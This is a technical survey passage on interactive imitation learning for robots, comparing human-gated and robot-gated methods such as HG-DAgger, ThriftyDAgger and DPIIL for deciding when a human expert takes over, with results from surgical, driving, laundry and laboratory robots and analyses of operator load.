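The best-known recent demonstration of imitation-trained surgery is SRT-H, which a team led by Johns Hopkins University researchers published in 2025. One of its learned policies chooses the next subtask and describes it in words, and a second turns that description into motions. SRT-H carried out the stage of gallbladder removal in which a surgeon clips and cuts a duct and an artery. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders it attempted, without human intervention.

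However, these organs came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing, and a mistake couldn't hurt a patient. Human surgeons had provided the demonstrations, and the test covered only one stage of the operation. After eight successes in eight attempts, the true failure rate could also still be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence. At the harm per failure given in the table, a surgeon should watch even if the true rate is a small fraction of that.

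*Towards a Surgeon-in-the-Loop Ophthalmic Robotic Apprentice using Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Gomaa, Mahdy and colleagues, 2023) trains a program to make the first cut of cataract surgery in a simulated eye. The surgeon is "in the loop" only through recorded demonstrations, which adapt the program to that surgeon's technique. The simulation ends an attempt as a failure as soon as the knife cuts the wrong tissue. This is the worst case for the recovery cost μ, because the expert cannot save the run after the mistake.

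A surgeon can prevent such an error only before the cut. One way to give them enough time is to have the robot pause for approval before each irreversible action. The surgeon can then stop a larger share of errors because they no longer have to react to a moving knife. Approval takes extra time, but a procedure with a few clips and cuts needs only a few pauses.

### Human-gated learning

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) was an early method that let a person watch a robot and teach it at the same time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed it because ordinary DAgger gives human experts too little control. Because of DAgger's random draw, the car responds only some of the time when a driver turns the wheel, which the driver experiences as a delay. People tend to overcorrect for delays, and their overcorrections then become training labels.

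HG-DAgger leaves the switching to the human:

1. The policy drives until the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe state.
2. The expert takes over and has sole control until the car is safe again.
3. The computer adds only the expert's actions during the takeover to the training data.
4. The expert hands back control, and after a batch of runs the engineer retrains the policy on all the data.

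Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a driving task in which the policy had to weave between stationary cars spaced about 30 metres apart on a two-lane, one-way road. They first trained a policy by behavior cloning on 10,000 expert actions. Starting from this policy, they ran five more rounds of training with each of behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger, adding up to 2,000 expert actions per round. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more often, possibly because the human's labels were getting worse.

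Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board at all times. In tests on five obstacle layouts, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Because there were so few events, they treated the road test only as a sign that the method deserved more real-world trials. They also warned that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognize danger and react to it.

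The takeovers serve another purpose too, since they show how uncertain the policy was when a human lost confidence in it. The policy in HG-DAgger is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained for the same task. Where the training data is thin, the networks tend to disagree. Kelly and colleagues called the size of this disagreement doubt:

d = ‖diag(C)‖₂

where C is the covariance matrix of the networks' actions, so its diagonal holds the variance of each action component, here steering and speed. The computer records the doubt at the start of every takeover. The safety threshold τ is the average of the last quarter of these records, which come from policies most like the finished one.

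To check the threshold τ, they started simulated runs from similar positions with doubt above and below it. Runs that started above τ had about 12 times as many collisions per metre and 20 times as many road departures as runs that started below it. When the policy left the road, it stayed off for an average of 3.7 seconds after a high-doubt start and 1.6 seconds after a low-doubt start.

The result shows that doubt was informative about danger in this task, but the way τ is calculated limits its use as an alarm. Because τ is an average, some of the recorded takeovers must have happened at lower doubt, unless all the values were identical. A robot that called for help only above τ would have kept driving in those cases. The threshold also depends on how quickly the expert reacted. If doubt rises as the car gets into more danger, late takeovers raise τ, and the robot would then call for help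 later.

### Human gating for large robot models

Developers now use the same scheme with vision-language-action models. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 6.6-billion-parameter model from the appliance maker Midea that folds laundry with two arms. After training on about 5,000 hours of general demonstrations, the robot tried to fold different kinds of clothing while a human operator supervised. The operator took over when the robot became unsafe, unstable or clearly inefficient, returned the cloth to a usable state, and then handed control back. As in HG-DAgger, the computer recorded only the human's actions during these takeovers as corrections.

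The finished model folded shirts, skirts, pants and towels in 92.5% of attempts, with 20 attempts for each kind. An adapted version of the π0 model managed 76.3%. Most of the gap came from towels, which the finished model folded in 100% of attempts and the adapted π0 in 55%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human corrections, because the two models also differ in design and earlier training. The amount of general demonstration data alone can have a large effect. When Su and colleagues increased it from 500 to 5,000 hours and kept the shirt-folding data the same, success on shirts rose from 55% to 100%.

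A failed fold costs almost nothing, so the cost rule would never justify watching a laundry robot to prevent harm. During training, however, each correction can also improve later runs. If v is the value of the corrections collected in one run, watching pays when

p · H · s + v > w

As the policy improves, takeovers become less frequent and v shrinks. Su and colleagues suggest using the takeover rate to judge whether more corrections are still needed. This works only if the operator stays equally alert, because the rate can also fall when the operator starts to trust the robot and intervenes later or less often.

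### Late takeovers

Operators often react late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise policies in a simple driving simulator. They instructed the supervisors to become more tolerant as the policy improved, but delays also arose without this instruction. Several times, a supervisor didn't react in time. Others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the policy would correct it, and some took control too late to prevent a crash.

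Late takeovers also provide worse training data. If a robot slowly veers off a path toward a tree and the expert takes over just before impact, the recording shows how to avoid a tree at close range but not how to stay on the path.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of late takeovers with a simulated humanoid that was too difficult for people to control, so a program acted as the expert. They used HG-DAgger to train three policies on datasets of equal size that differed only in how late the expert took over. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. The measure of runs that ended early roughly tripled between short and long delays. Any benefit from showing the policy a wider range of bad states was too small to make up for the missing early corrections.

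The proposed remedy is to ask the expert how late each takeover came, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that nobody could prevent. The answers let the computer compare stretches of driving. If an expert who was tolerating large errors still took over, the policy must have been driving worse than in a stretch where a stricter expert saw no reason to step in. The computer learns a cost function from many such comparisons, then trains the policy to avoid high-cost actions, including in states without expert labels.

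In the simulated highway task, 34% of this method's runs ended early because the car crashed or left its course, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The car drove slightly slower but traveled nearly twice as far. When the computer replaced the expert's own ratings with the tolerance the expert had been told to apply, 58% of runs ended early, so the ratings mattered. On a roundabout the difference was smaller, with 24% of this method's runs ending early against 36% for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, fewer of this method's runs ended early, but it completed about as many as HG-DAgger.

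The method can improve later policies, but it can't help in a run where the expert reacted too late. Operators should therefore estimate s for the cost rule from takeovers that prevented harm. If they assume that a qualified person who is present stops every visible error, their estimate will be too high.

### Watching several robots at once

Sharing a watcher among several robots lowers w for each one, but it also lowers s. Suppose an operator cycles through 20 video feeds and looks at each for three seconds, so a full cycle takes a minute. If a failure is visible for six seconds before it does harm, the operator has at most a 15% chance of looking at the right feed during that time. With two feeds, the cycle takes six seconds, and the operator always sees the right feed at least briefly.

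For the delivery robot in the table's third row, sharing the operator among 20 robots would cut the cost of watching from $10 to 50 cents per trip. If s remained at 50%, the operator would still prevent $1 of harm per trip and would be worth the money. If s fell to 15%, the operator would prevent only 30 cents of harm and would again cost more than they save.

Real operators don't look at every feed equally. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the gaze of 12 people as each spent eight minutes watching recordings of two robots on six video feeds. Each person looked mostly at a few feeds, but which feeds varied from person to person. When people looked from one robot's feeds to the other's, the robot they turned to was making precise arm and gripper movements more often than the frequency of those movements would predict. It was driving or standing still less often than predicted.

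This pattern could be dangerous, because a motionless robot may need help. One participant reported getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again only when it seemed to find a new object. Others realized afterwards that they had stopped paying attention when a scene became predictable. These lapses happened within eight minutes, even though Zhou and colleagues had told participants to talk aloud to the robots to stay focused. The study recorded gaze and people's explanations for it, not how many failures they missed, so it can't be used to estimate s. But it suggests that people would struggle to stay attentive during a long shift with many reliable robots.

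### Two people for twelve robots

One way to reduce the problem is to have one person watch for trouble and another fix it. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve robots this way with two people. A floor operator walks among the robots, watches them, resets the objects after each attempt, and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot is about to fail. A teleoperator sits with a virtual-reality headset and takes control of whichever robot needs a correction.

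This division frees teleoperators, whose skill is scarcer, from walking around and resetting test tubes. Learning to give good, consistent corrections can take them weeks or months. The floor operator, who sees every robot for hours, learns where the policy tends to fail and can deliberately set up those situations. A learned program also monitors the robots and can request a takeover. It is trained on the moments when the floor operator pressed the key.

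When a request comes in, the robot discards its remaining planned actions and waits until the teleoperator's controls are connected. A delay therefore wastes some working time but usually does no damage. After one or two rounds of training, the policies succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts at four laboratory tasks, such as putting a beaker into a refrigerator and moving filled test tubes between racks.

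Zhai and colleagues also trained on recordings of the robots' unsupervised work. A separate model cut each recording into segments and removed the idle time and the actions that led to failures. Adding the remaining segments to the human corrections increased the success rate by 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on the same number of corrections alone.

The setup needed only one person for every six robots, but someone still watched the whole time. The ratio also comes from laboratory training, where the typical accident is a dropped beaker or a spilled liquid. It doesn't show that two people could safely supervise twelve robots working among the public.

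### Delivery fleets and operators on call

Delivery companies go further and stop watching continuously. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that the Korean food-delivery platform Baemin started robot deliveries in Seoul with four robots in February 2025 and now has more than 20. The robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. One remote operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start, and interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of what they were at first.

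The company attributes its improvements to no longer having operators watch every robot continuously. The system now gives them a specific task when a robot needs help. If an operator earned $20 an hour, going from two or three robots per operator to 20 would cut the cost of supervision from $7–$10 per robot-hour to $1.

These are the company's own figures, and they describe the economics of operators rather than the quality of an imitation-trained policy. Lee doesn't report how the company trained its driving software or how many accidents the robots had. Measuring by distance also makes the robots look more independent than they are. A robot that waits ten minutes at a curb for an operator adds nothing to the distance driven with help, even though it can't work during that time. The fleet now drives more than 7,000 kilometres a month by itself, so the 0.8% driven with help is still around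 56 kilometres a month.

An operator on call can help only if the system detects that something is wrong. If a robot drives into a construction site without detecting a problem, it won't call the operator, though an expert watching all the time might notice. With an operator on call, s in the cost rule therefore depends mainly on how well the robot detects its own failures. Hoque and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement with people who supervised three simulated robots, as the next section describes.

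### Operator load and waiting for help

If robots do call when they need help, the number that one operator can serve depends on how long each works alone and how much help it needs. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, estimate the operator's load as

ρ = N · T_int / T_auto

where N is the number of robots, T_int is the intervention time one robot needs, and T_auto is the time it spends working autonomously. A load of 1 means that the operator is busy all the time.

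Qiao and colleagues' robots practice hard tasks, such as inserting a test tube into a rack, and then undo them to prepare for the next attempt. If a robot fails to undo the task, its arm returns to a safe starting position and a person restores the scene. The researchers measured both times with one robot and calculated the load for ten.

| Task | Autonomous time | Intervention time | Estimated load with ten robots |
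|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 8.5% |
| Mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 30.8% |
| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 22.3% |

Even on the test-tube task, the most demanding of the four, ten robots would keep one operator busy only 31% of the time. At that rate, one operator would have time for 32 robots, but this average doesn't account for several robots needing help at once.

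At any given moment, a test-tube robot needs help with a probability of about 42/1,365, or 3.1%. If the robots fail independently and each gets help immediately, the binomial formula gives the chance that two or more of ten need help at once:

1 − 0.969¹⁰ − 10 · 0.031 · 0.969⁹ ≈ 3.6%

This is a share of *time*, so it understates how often a robot calls for help when another already needs it. For each call, the chance that at least one of the other nine robots already needs help is about 24%. The next table extends the calculation to other fleet sizes.

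| Robots per operator | Average load | Time when two or more need help | Calls made while another robot needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 0.9% | 12% |
| 10 | 31% | 3.6% | 24% |
| 20 | 62% | 12% | 45% |
| 30 | 92% | 24% | 60% |

With a single operator, the real overlap is larger, because a robot that waits needs help for longer. Suppose each robot makes one call per 1,365 seconds of work on average, and the calls vary randomly in length around an average of 42 seconds. A standard queueing model then predicts that 27% of calls from a fleet of ten will have to wait, and that those calls will wait 54 seconds on average. In the test-tube runs, the 42 seconds were a total for all the failed resets, so individual calls were probably shorter, and waits would be too.

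Other effects make the load higher than the formula's estimate. A remote operator who switches to an unfamiliar scene needs time to understand it before acting. If this added 18 seconds to the 42, the load for ten robots would rise from 31% to 44%. Calls may also come in clusters. Heavy rain, a network fault or a bad software update can affect every robot in a fleet at once, so all ten might need help together even when the long-run average load is manageable. Qiao and colleagues suggest staggering the robots' work and queueing the alerts, but they haven't tested either with several robots.

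The harm done by waiting for an expert depends on what the robot can do in the meantime. A robot arm that can rest in its starting position may lose only working time. A delivery robot that stops on a sidewalk may merely be in the way, but one that stops in the middle of a crosswalk endangers itself and others. A surgical robot may have no safe way to wait once a patient is bleeding. A company that plans to share one operator among many robots therefore needs to know how long each robot can safely wait, and how often the operator will take longer than that to respond.

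## How a robot decides when to call the expert

A gate is the rule that decides whether the policy or the expert acts. In HG-DAgger, a person watching the robot makes this decision. A robot-gated system instead calculates a score at every step and calls the expert when the score crosses a threshold. The most obvious score is the discrepancy between the policy's action and the expert's, but the robot can't calculate it until the expert gives an action. The robot therefore has to predict the discrepancy or measure something else.

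### Predicting disagreement

Zhang and Cho, in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, trained a second network to predict when the policy would disagree with the expert. They called this network a safety classifier and the training loop built on it SafeDAgger. Each training example consists of a state s and a label:

unsafe(s) = 1 if ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖ > τ, and 0 otherwise

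Here π(s) is the policy's action, π*(s) is the expert's, and τ is a fixed threshold. Once trained, the classifier needs only the current camera image, processed by the policy's network. It outputs the probability that the state is unsafe, and the expert drives whenever that probability is at least 0.5.

Zhang and Cho tested the method in a car-racing simulator, where the expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car. They set τ so that about a fifth of the initial training examples counted as unsafe. With the classifier, even a plain cloned policy completed all its laps on the test tracks. The expert drove 7.1% of the time on empty tracks and 10.8% of the time in traffic. SafeDAgger also needed fewer labels than ordinary DAgger, because the expert labeled only the states that the classifier marked as unsafe. Ordinary DAgger queried the expert up to 39 times as often per round.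 After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly on its own.

A classifier can succeed where the policy fails because its task is easier. For instance, it may learn that a crowded road is harder than an empty one without learning how to steer through traffic. But the classifier depends on image features computed by the policy's network, so it can't detect an obstacle that those features leave out. The test also avoided the problem of reaction time, since the expert was a program that could take over instantly. To give a human some warning, Zhang and Cho trained another classifier to predict disagreement one second ahead, and the results were similar.

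### Separate thresholds for calling and releasing

SafeDAgger uses one threshold both to call the expert and to hand control back. When the score stays near that threshold, control can switch back and forth every few steps. In the simulated ring task, SafeDAgger called the human 334 times during training, and each call lasted about five actions on average.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, describe the burden on the expert as

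B = L · C + D

where C is the number of switches in either direction, L is the time one switch takes, and D is the number of actions the expert performs. Suppose a switch takes as long as 30 actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20 · 30 + 20 = 620 units of time, while two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 4 · 30 + 20 = 140. The expert performs 20 actions in both cases.

LazyDAgger calls the expert in the same way as SafeDAgger but has a stricter rule for ending a takeover. While the expert is in control, the computer can measure the discrepancy between the expert's action and the robot's directly, so it doesn't need the classifier. It returns control to the robot only when the discrepancy falls below a second, lower threshold. Like DART, LazyDAgger adds noise to the expert's commands.

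In three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger on average. It matched DAgger's performance with 88% fewer expert actions. On a physical robot that smoothed fabric, it again made 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger, and its success rate with an expert available was 60% higher.

A robot that calls the expert less often can also miss moments when it needs help. In training on the ring task, LazyDAgger called the expert only 82 times, but 30 of its 67 attempts failed, compared with 25 of 73 for SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger's calling threshold was almost twice SafeDAgger's in that experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

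### Why one distance doesn't fit every state

Even with a perfect prediction of the discrepancy, a fixed threshold treats errors of the same size alike wherever they occur, as the squared-error loss in behavior cloning does. Suppose the gate calls the expert whenever the policy's movement differs from the expert's by more than 5 millimetres. It would call for an 8-millimetre difference in open space, which the arm could easily correct later, but not for a 3-millimetre difference at the tip of the peg, which could wedge the ring. Lowering the threshold to 2 millimetres would fix the second case but cause many more needless calls in open space.

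Menda and colleagues argue that the permitted discrepancy should shrink as the robot gets closer to failure. A robot without a model of its surroundings can't directly measure how close it is to failure, so EnsembleDAgger uses doubt as a substitute.

### Doubt

As in HG-DAgger, the policy is an ensemble of networks. Its action ā is the average of their outputs, and its doubt σ² is the variance among them. The policy may act only if both of these conditions hold:

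‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

where a* is the expert's action and τ and χ are fixed thresholds. If either condition fails, the expert acts.

The second condition relies on the assumption that experts avoid danger and that unfamiliar states, where the networks tend to disagree, are therefore closer to failure.

Menda and colleagues first compared the two conditions on an inverted pendulum, a rod that the policy has to balance upright. The rod's angle and speed fully describe its state, so the researchers could map every state in which a rule let the policy act. They adjusted the thresholds so that each rule let the policy act in the same share of states.

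The discrepancy condition let the policy act in states scattered across the map, including some dangerous ones far from any training data, where its action happened to match the expert's. Near the expert's path, the condition rarely let the policy move the rod anywhere new, so the data was hardly more informative than ordinary demonstrations. The doubt condition let the policy act mainly around the states the expert had labeled. The policy could move the rod to the edge of this region, where the expert took over. The resulting policy could balance the rod by itself from many more starting positions.

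The second experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each condition and measured how well the policy ran alone and with the expert. For the same loss in joint performance, the doubt condition produced a better policy than the discrepancy condition. Using both conditions made the joint system more cautious and always improved its score, but it improved the learned policy in only one of the five settings, and only slightly. These scores measured distance run and did not count accidents.

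EnsembleDAgger saves the expert little work because it needs the expert's action at every step, either to compare with the robot's action when doubt is low or to carry out when doubt is high. A program can easily supply these actions, but requiring them from a human defeats the purpose of calling one only when needed. EnsembleDAgger is better understood as a rule for making training safer. Dropping the first condition, the comparison, would make the rule truly robot-gated, but nothing would then limit how far the robot's action could differ from the expert's when doubt is low.

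A robot that relies on doubt to decide when to call the expert can also miss danger in familiar places. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks have "bottleneck" states, where the expert must often go near danger to reach the goal. Every ring demonstration ends at the peg, so the networks have plenty of data there and may agree closely even though the ring has almost no room to move.

### Doubt about states the robot has not reached yet

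A robot that measures its uncertainty only in the current state may call the expert too late. In *SAFARI* (Di Palo and Johns, 2020), the robot predicts where its policy would take it over the next few steps. One network predicts the policy's next action, another predicts the state that would follow, and repeating this gives a short predicted path. A third network, a denoising autoencoder, scores how familiar the states along the path are. It was trained to remove noise from demonstrated states, so it tends to make larger errors on states unlike them. When the average error exceeds a threshold, the robot stops and can ask for a demonstration.

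In two simulated tasks, looking up to ten steps ahead let the robot predict failures sooner with about the same accuracy. Di Palo and Johns also tested whether requested demonstrations were more useful than ordinary ones, using a physical arm that pushed an object to a target. A policy trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts, compared with 20 of 25 when the robot had requested 40 of the 50 demonstrations.

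The predicted path can be wrong. The network that predicts the next state learned from the same demonstrations as the policy, so its predictions are likely to be worst in unfamiliar situations, where the warning matters most.

### Predicted risk

ThriftyDAgger adds an estimate of whether the policy will complete the task. This lets the robot call for help in a familiar state where it often fails, such as when the ring is wedged against the peg.

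Hoque and colleagues train a network Q(s, a) to estimate the chance of reaching the goal if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The training target for each recorded step is

- 1 if the state is a goal state;
- γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) otherwise, where s′ is the next state and γ is slightly below 1.

Each estimate therefore depends on the estimate for the next state. Over many updates, information about success spreads backward from the goal to earlier states. Predicted risk is 1 − Q(s, π(s)). With γ = 0.9999, as used in the experiments, certain success 100 steps away still gives Q ≈ 0.99, so the delay alone adds little to the predicted risk.

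During a run, ThriftyDAgger follows these rules:

1. While the policy is acting, the robot calls the expert if doubt *or* predicted risk is above its calling threshold.
2. While the expert is acting, the robot takes control back only if the true discrepancy *and* predicted risk are both below their release thresholds.

The expert hands back control only when risk falls below a threshold lower than the one for calling, which lengthens takeovers as in LazyDAgger. Checking risk also makes it less likely that the expert hands back control too early when the policy and the expert happen to agree for a single step. The user chooses how often the robot may call, and the computer sets the calling thresholds from that limit.

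Hoque and colleagues measured the robot's doubt with five networks, each trained on a random resample of the expert's data. They tested the system on the ring task and on stacking one block on another in simulation. They also had a physical da Vinci surgical robot route a cable around four pegs. The table gives success rates after training for the policy alone and for the policy with an expert available.

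| Method | Ring, alone | Ring, with help | Blocks, alone | Cable, alone | Cable, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 24/100 | – | 5/100 | 0/15 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 3/100 | – | – |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 40/100 | – | – |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 56/100 | 10/15 | 15/15 |
| ThriftyDAgger without doubt | 49/100 | 12/20 | 8/100 | – | – |
| ThriftyDAgger without predicted risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 31/100 | – | – |
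| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 52/100 | 12/15 | 15/15 |

ThriftyDAgger clearly outperformed the earlier robot-gated methods on the ring task, and removing either score made it worse. The comparison with HG-DAgger is less clear. ThriftyDAgger called the human 84 times during ring training, compared with 124 human-initiated takeovers under HG-DAgger, but its takeovers lasted much longer, so its final policy learned from 6,840 human actions rather than 4,392. The extra data may account for some of the 16-point difference. HG-DAgger did slightly better on the blocks, and 15 cable attempts are too few to distinguish 12 successes from 10.

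HG-DAgger was also more reliable during training. Across the three tasks, 1 of its 228 attempts failed, compared with 21 of 227 for ThriftyDAgger. A failure usually meant only that the robot ran out of time, but the result suggests that an attentive person noticed trouble that the robot's gate did not detect. The person watched every attempt with HG-DAgger but was free between calls with ThriftyDAgger.

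### Three robots and a card game

A robot-gated system should have a larger advantage when one person supervises several robots. Hoque and colleagues tested this with ten people, some of whom had no experience with robotics. Each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime told them that a robot needed help. If several robots called at once, the robots waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants had no card game and watched all three robots continuously.

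| Method | Rings threaded | Takeovers | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people threaded 80% more rings than with HG-DAgger, even though they were also playing a game. They reported less mental effort and frustration than with HG-DAgger or SafeDAgger. Some found it hard to track three robots at once with HG-DAgger, and SafeDAgger's repeated requests for help in similar situations annoyed people.

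This is good evidence that well-timed calls can make a person more productive, but weaker evidence about safety, because a simulated robot could wait in the queue without causing harm. The study measured completed tasks, not how often a robot reached a dangerous state without calling.

### Using the expert's speed to estimate clearance

Training a risk estimator can itself be dangerous, because the robot has to fail in order to produce examples of failure. Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, instead looked for signs of danger in successful demonstrations. People slow down when they have little room for error. An operator might move a ring quickly across the table and slowly over the peg, so the recorded speed contains information about clearance.

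Their method, DPIIL, trains a network to predict the average μ and standard deviation σ of the expert's speed in each state. The better of its two versions then calculates

risk(s) = doubt(s) / (μ(s) + σ(s))

and calls the expert when the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose doubt is 0.02 both in open space and at the peg, while μ + σ is 10 centimetres per second in open space and 1 at the peg. The risk scores are then 0.002 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.01 would leave the policy in control in open space and call the expert at the peg. A gate based on doubt alone couldn't distinguish the two.

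In a simulated task with two narrow openings, Oh and Matsubara measured how many training attempts succeeded with each gate. DPIIL reached 96%, compared with 78% for ThriftyDAgger, 73% for doubt alone and 52% for DAgger's random switching. The final policies differed much less when they ran without help. The one trained with doubt alone succeeded in 96% of attempts, and DPIIL's in 100%. Measuring clearance therefore mainly made training safer. But the simulated expert was a program written to slow down in narrow places, so the method's main assumption held by design.

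The second test used a physical arm and four people with robotics experience. In one task, the arm had to thread a ring with 2 millimetres of clearance. About 40% of training attempts succeeded with the doubt-only gate, and all succeeded with DPIIL. DPIIL also made fewer calls, an average of 16 compared with about 20. The thresholds were set so that the robot would call the human in half of the training states, so the test doesn't show how DPIIL performs when experts are scarce.

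A demonstrator who rushes through a narrow gap will make that gap look safe. Oh and Matsubara had participants practice until they succeeded consistently, and the robot followed their hand movements directly. Speed may be a less reliable sign of clearance if an untrained operator uses a joystick. Oh and Matsubara suggest instead measuring how long the operator takes to decide on a movement.

### Learning when an expert would step in

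A robot can also learn when to call the expert from the expert's interventions. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a case in which a gate based on the policy's uncertainty fails. A car ahead suddenly turns right, and the expert sees that the robot car needs help. The policy's uncertainty stays below the threshold, so the robot car doesn't call the expert. Later, it calls the expert on a curve that the policy can already handle.

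In AIM, an expert first watches two runs and intervenes as needed. AIM then trains a network to score actions. The expert's recorded actions get a target score of −1. The policy's action in the same state gets +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. A second training objective passes high scores back to earlier states, so the robot can call the expert before it reaches the state where it would make the mistake. The robot calls when its proposed action scores high, and the expert hands back control when the robot's proposed action is close to the expert's again.

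The scores change as the policy improves. When the policy matches the expert in a state, its action there no longer gets the +1 target. If it keeps making a mistake in a familiar state, the score stays high, even if several copies of the policy would agree on that mistake.

Cai and colleagues compared the methods in a driving simulator, allowing each 2,000 steps of the expert's time. AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of test runs, close to the expert's 84%. ThriftyDAgger's succeeded in 58%, EnsembleDAgger's in 60% and HG-DAgger's in 61%. HG-DAgger was at a disadvantage because the time the expert spent watching counted toward the 2,000 steps, so it received about half as many expert actions as AIM. The two robot-gated methods, ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, received at least as many expert actions as AIM, so a shortage of them doesn't explain their lower success rates. AIM's success rate fell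 to 57% without the objective that passes scores back to earlier states.

AIM has not been tested with human experts. In all experiments, the expert was a trained network that responded at once and didn't get tired. AIM also uses a fixed distance to decide which actions count as mistakes, so it can still treat a harmless difference in open space like a dangerous one near an obstacle.

### Learning when help is useful

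All the gates so far are designed on the assumption that the expert's help will improve the situation. But a human who has just turned to an unfamiliar scene may give a poor instruction, or the robot may recover without one. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a gate that accounts for both how well the robot would do alone and how much a human would help.

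The robot explores tunnels and similar places. At each step, the gate receives the recent history of the robot's movement and explored area, plus maps of nearby obstacles. One part of the network predicts how much progress the robot will make alone, and another predicts its progress after human help. These predictions help to train the part that decides whether to call. That part learns from rewards for exploring new ground and for calls that lead to progress, and from penalties for unnecessary calls. The training data came from 134 simulated missions, in which a model of human operators supplied some of the interventions.

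In a physical test, 20 people each supervised a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot for three ten-minute sessions while checking the labels on objects the robot had detected. In one session, the robot never called. In another, it called under fixed rules, for example when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third, it used the learned gate.

| Measure | No calls | Fixed rules | Learned gate |
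|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Calls per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of calls followed by human help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned gate made fewer calls, and more of them led to progress. The robot called the expert mostly when the gate predicted that the robot would make little progress alone. Among those cases, it called more often when the gate predicted that help would be useful.

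The results may not carry over to imitation-trained policies, because a conventional planner controlled the robot's movement. The gate also learned to increase the area explored, which is a poor measure of safety. A robot exploring quickly may be heading toward a drop. If the gate predicts that a human can't help, it may keep the robot moving when stopping would be safer. In a risk-sensitive task, the robot should therefore use another safeguard when the gate predicts little benefit from help.

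### When every copy agrees on the wrong action

Doubt can miss danger because it measures how much the networks differ from each other, while danger depends on how much they differ from a correct action. Suppose five networks propose moving the ring 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 centimetres, but the correct distance is 2 centimetres. The proposals have a standard deviation of only about 0.06 centimetres, but their average is 1 centimetre too far. Adding more networks doesn't help if they all make the same error.

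The networks are likely to share errors because they learn from the same demonstrations. Resampling the data makes them differ somewhat, but it can't add a situation that nobody recorded. If the ring was always opaque in the demonstrations, all five networks may misjudge the edge of a transparent ring in the same way. They may also agree closely in a familiar state where the data only roughly indicates the correct action, as with Oh and Matsubara's narrow openings.

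Menda and colleagues assume that the expert has one preferred action in each state. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a large difference between networks may reflect two good options, so the robot may also call the expert unnecessarily.

Doubt is still useful despite shared errors. On the ring task, the version of ThriftyDAgger that called the expert only on doubt succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts with help, compared with 12 of 20 for the version that called only on predicted risk. But low doubt doesn't prove that an action is safe, especially in a narrow space or after a change that the demonstrations didn't cover.

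### When failures are too rare to learn from

Predicted risk can detect an error that all copies of the policy share, provided that the error has caused failures before. The need for past failures becomes a problem as the policy improves, because there are fewer of them to learn from. In the ring experiment, Hoque and colleagues collected ten attempts without help every 2,000 steps, or about 50 during training. If a policy fails in 1% of attempts, there is a 61% chance that 50 attempts would give the risk estimator no example of that policy failing.

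Takeovers reduce the evidence further. If an expert frees a wedged ring, the recording ends in success, and nobody learns whether the policy would have freed it alone. Letting the policy try without help would show this, but on a physical robot it exposes people and equipment to the failures the gate should prevent. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) raise the same objection to gates that require examples of failure.

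ThriftyDAgger partly addresses this by calling the expert in unfamiliar states regardless of predicted risk. Hoque and colleagues chose this design because they trusted the risk estimate only near its training data. Removing doubt from the gate severely reduced performance, especially on the block task, where success fell from 52% to 8%. Combining doubt and risk still misses a familiar-looking state in which the policy rarely fails, because doubt is low and there are few failures to raise the risk estimate. Gao and colleagues note that the performance of such a gate depends on the accuracy of both estimates.

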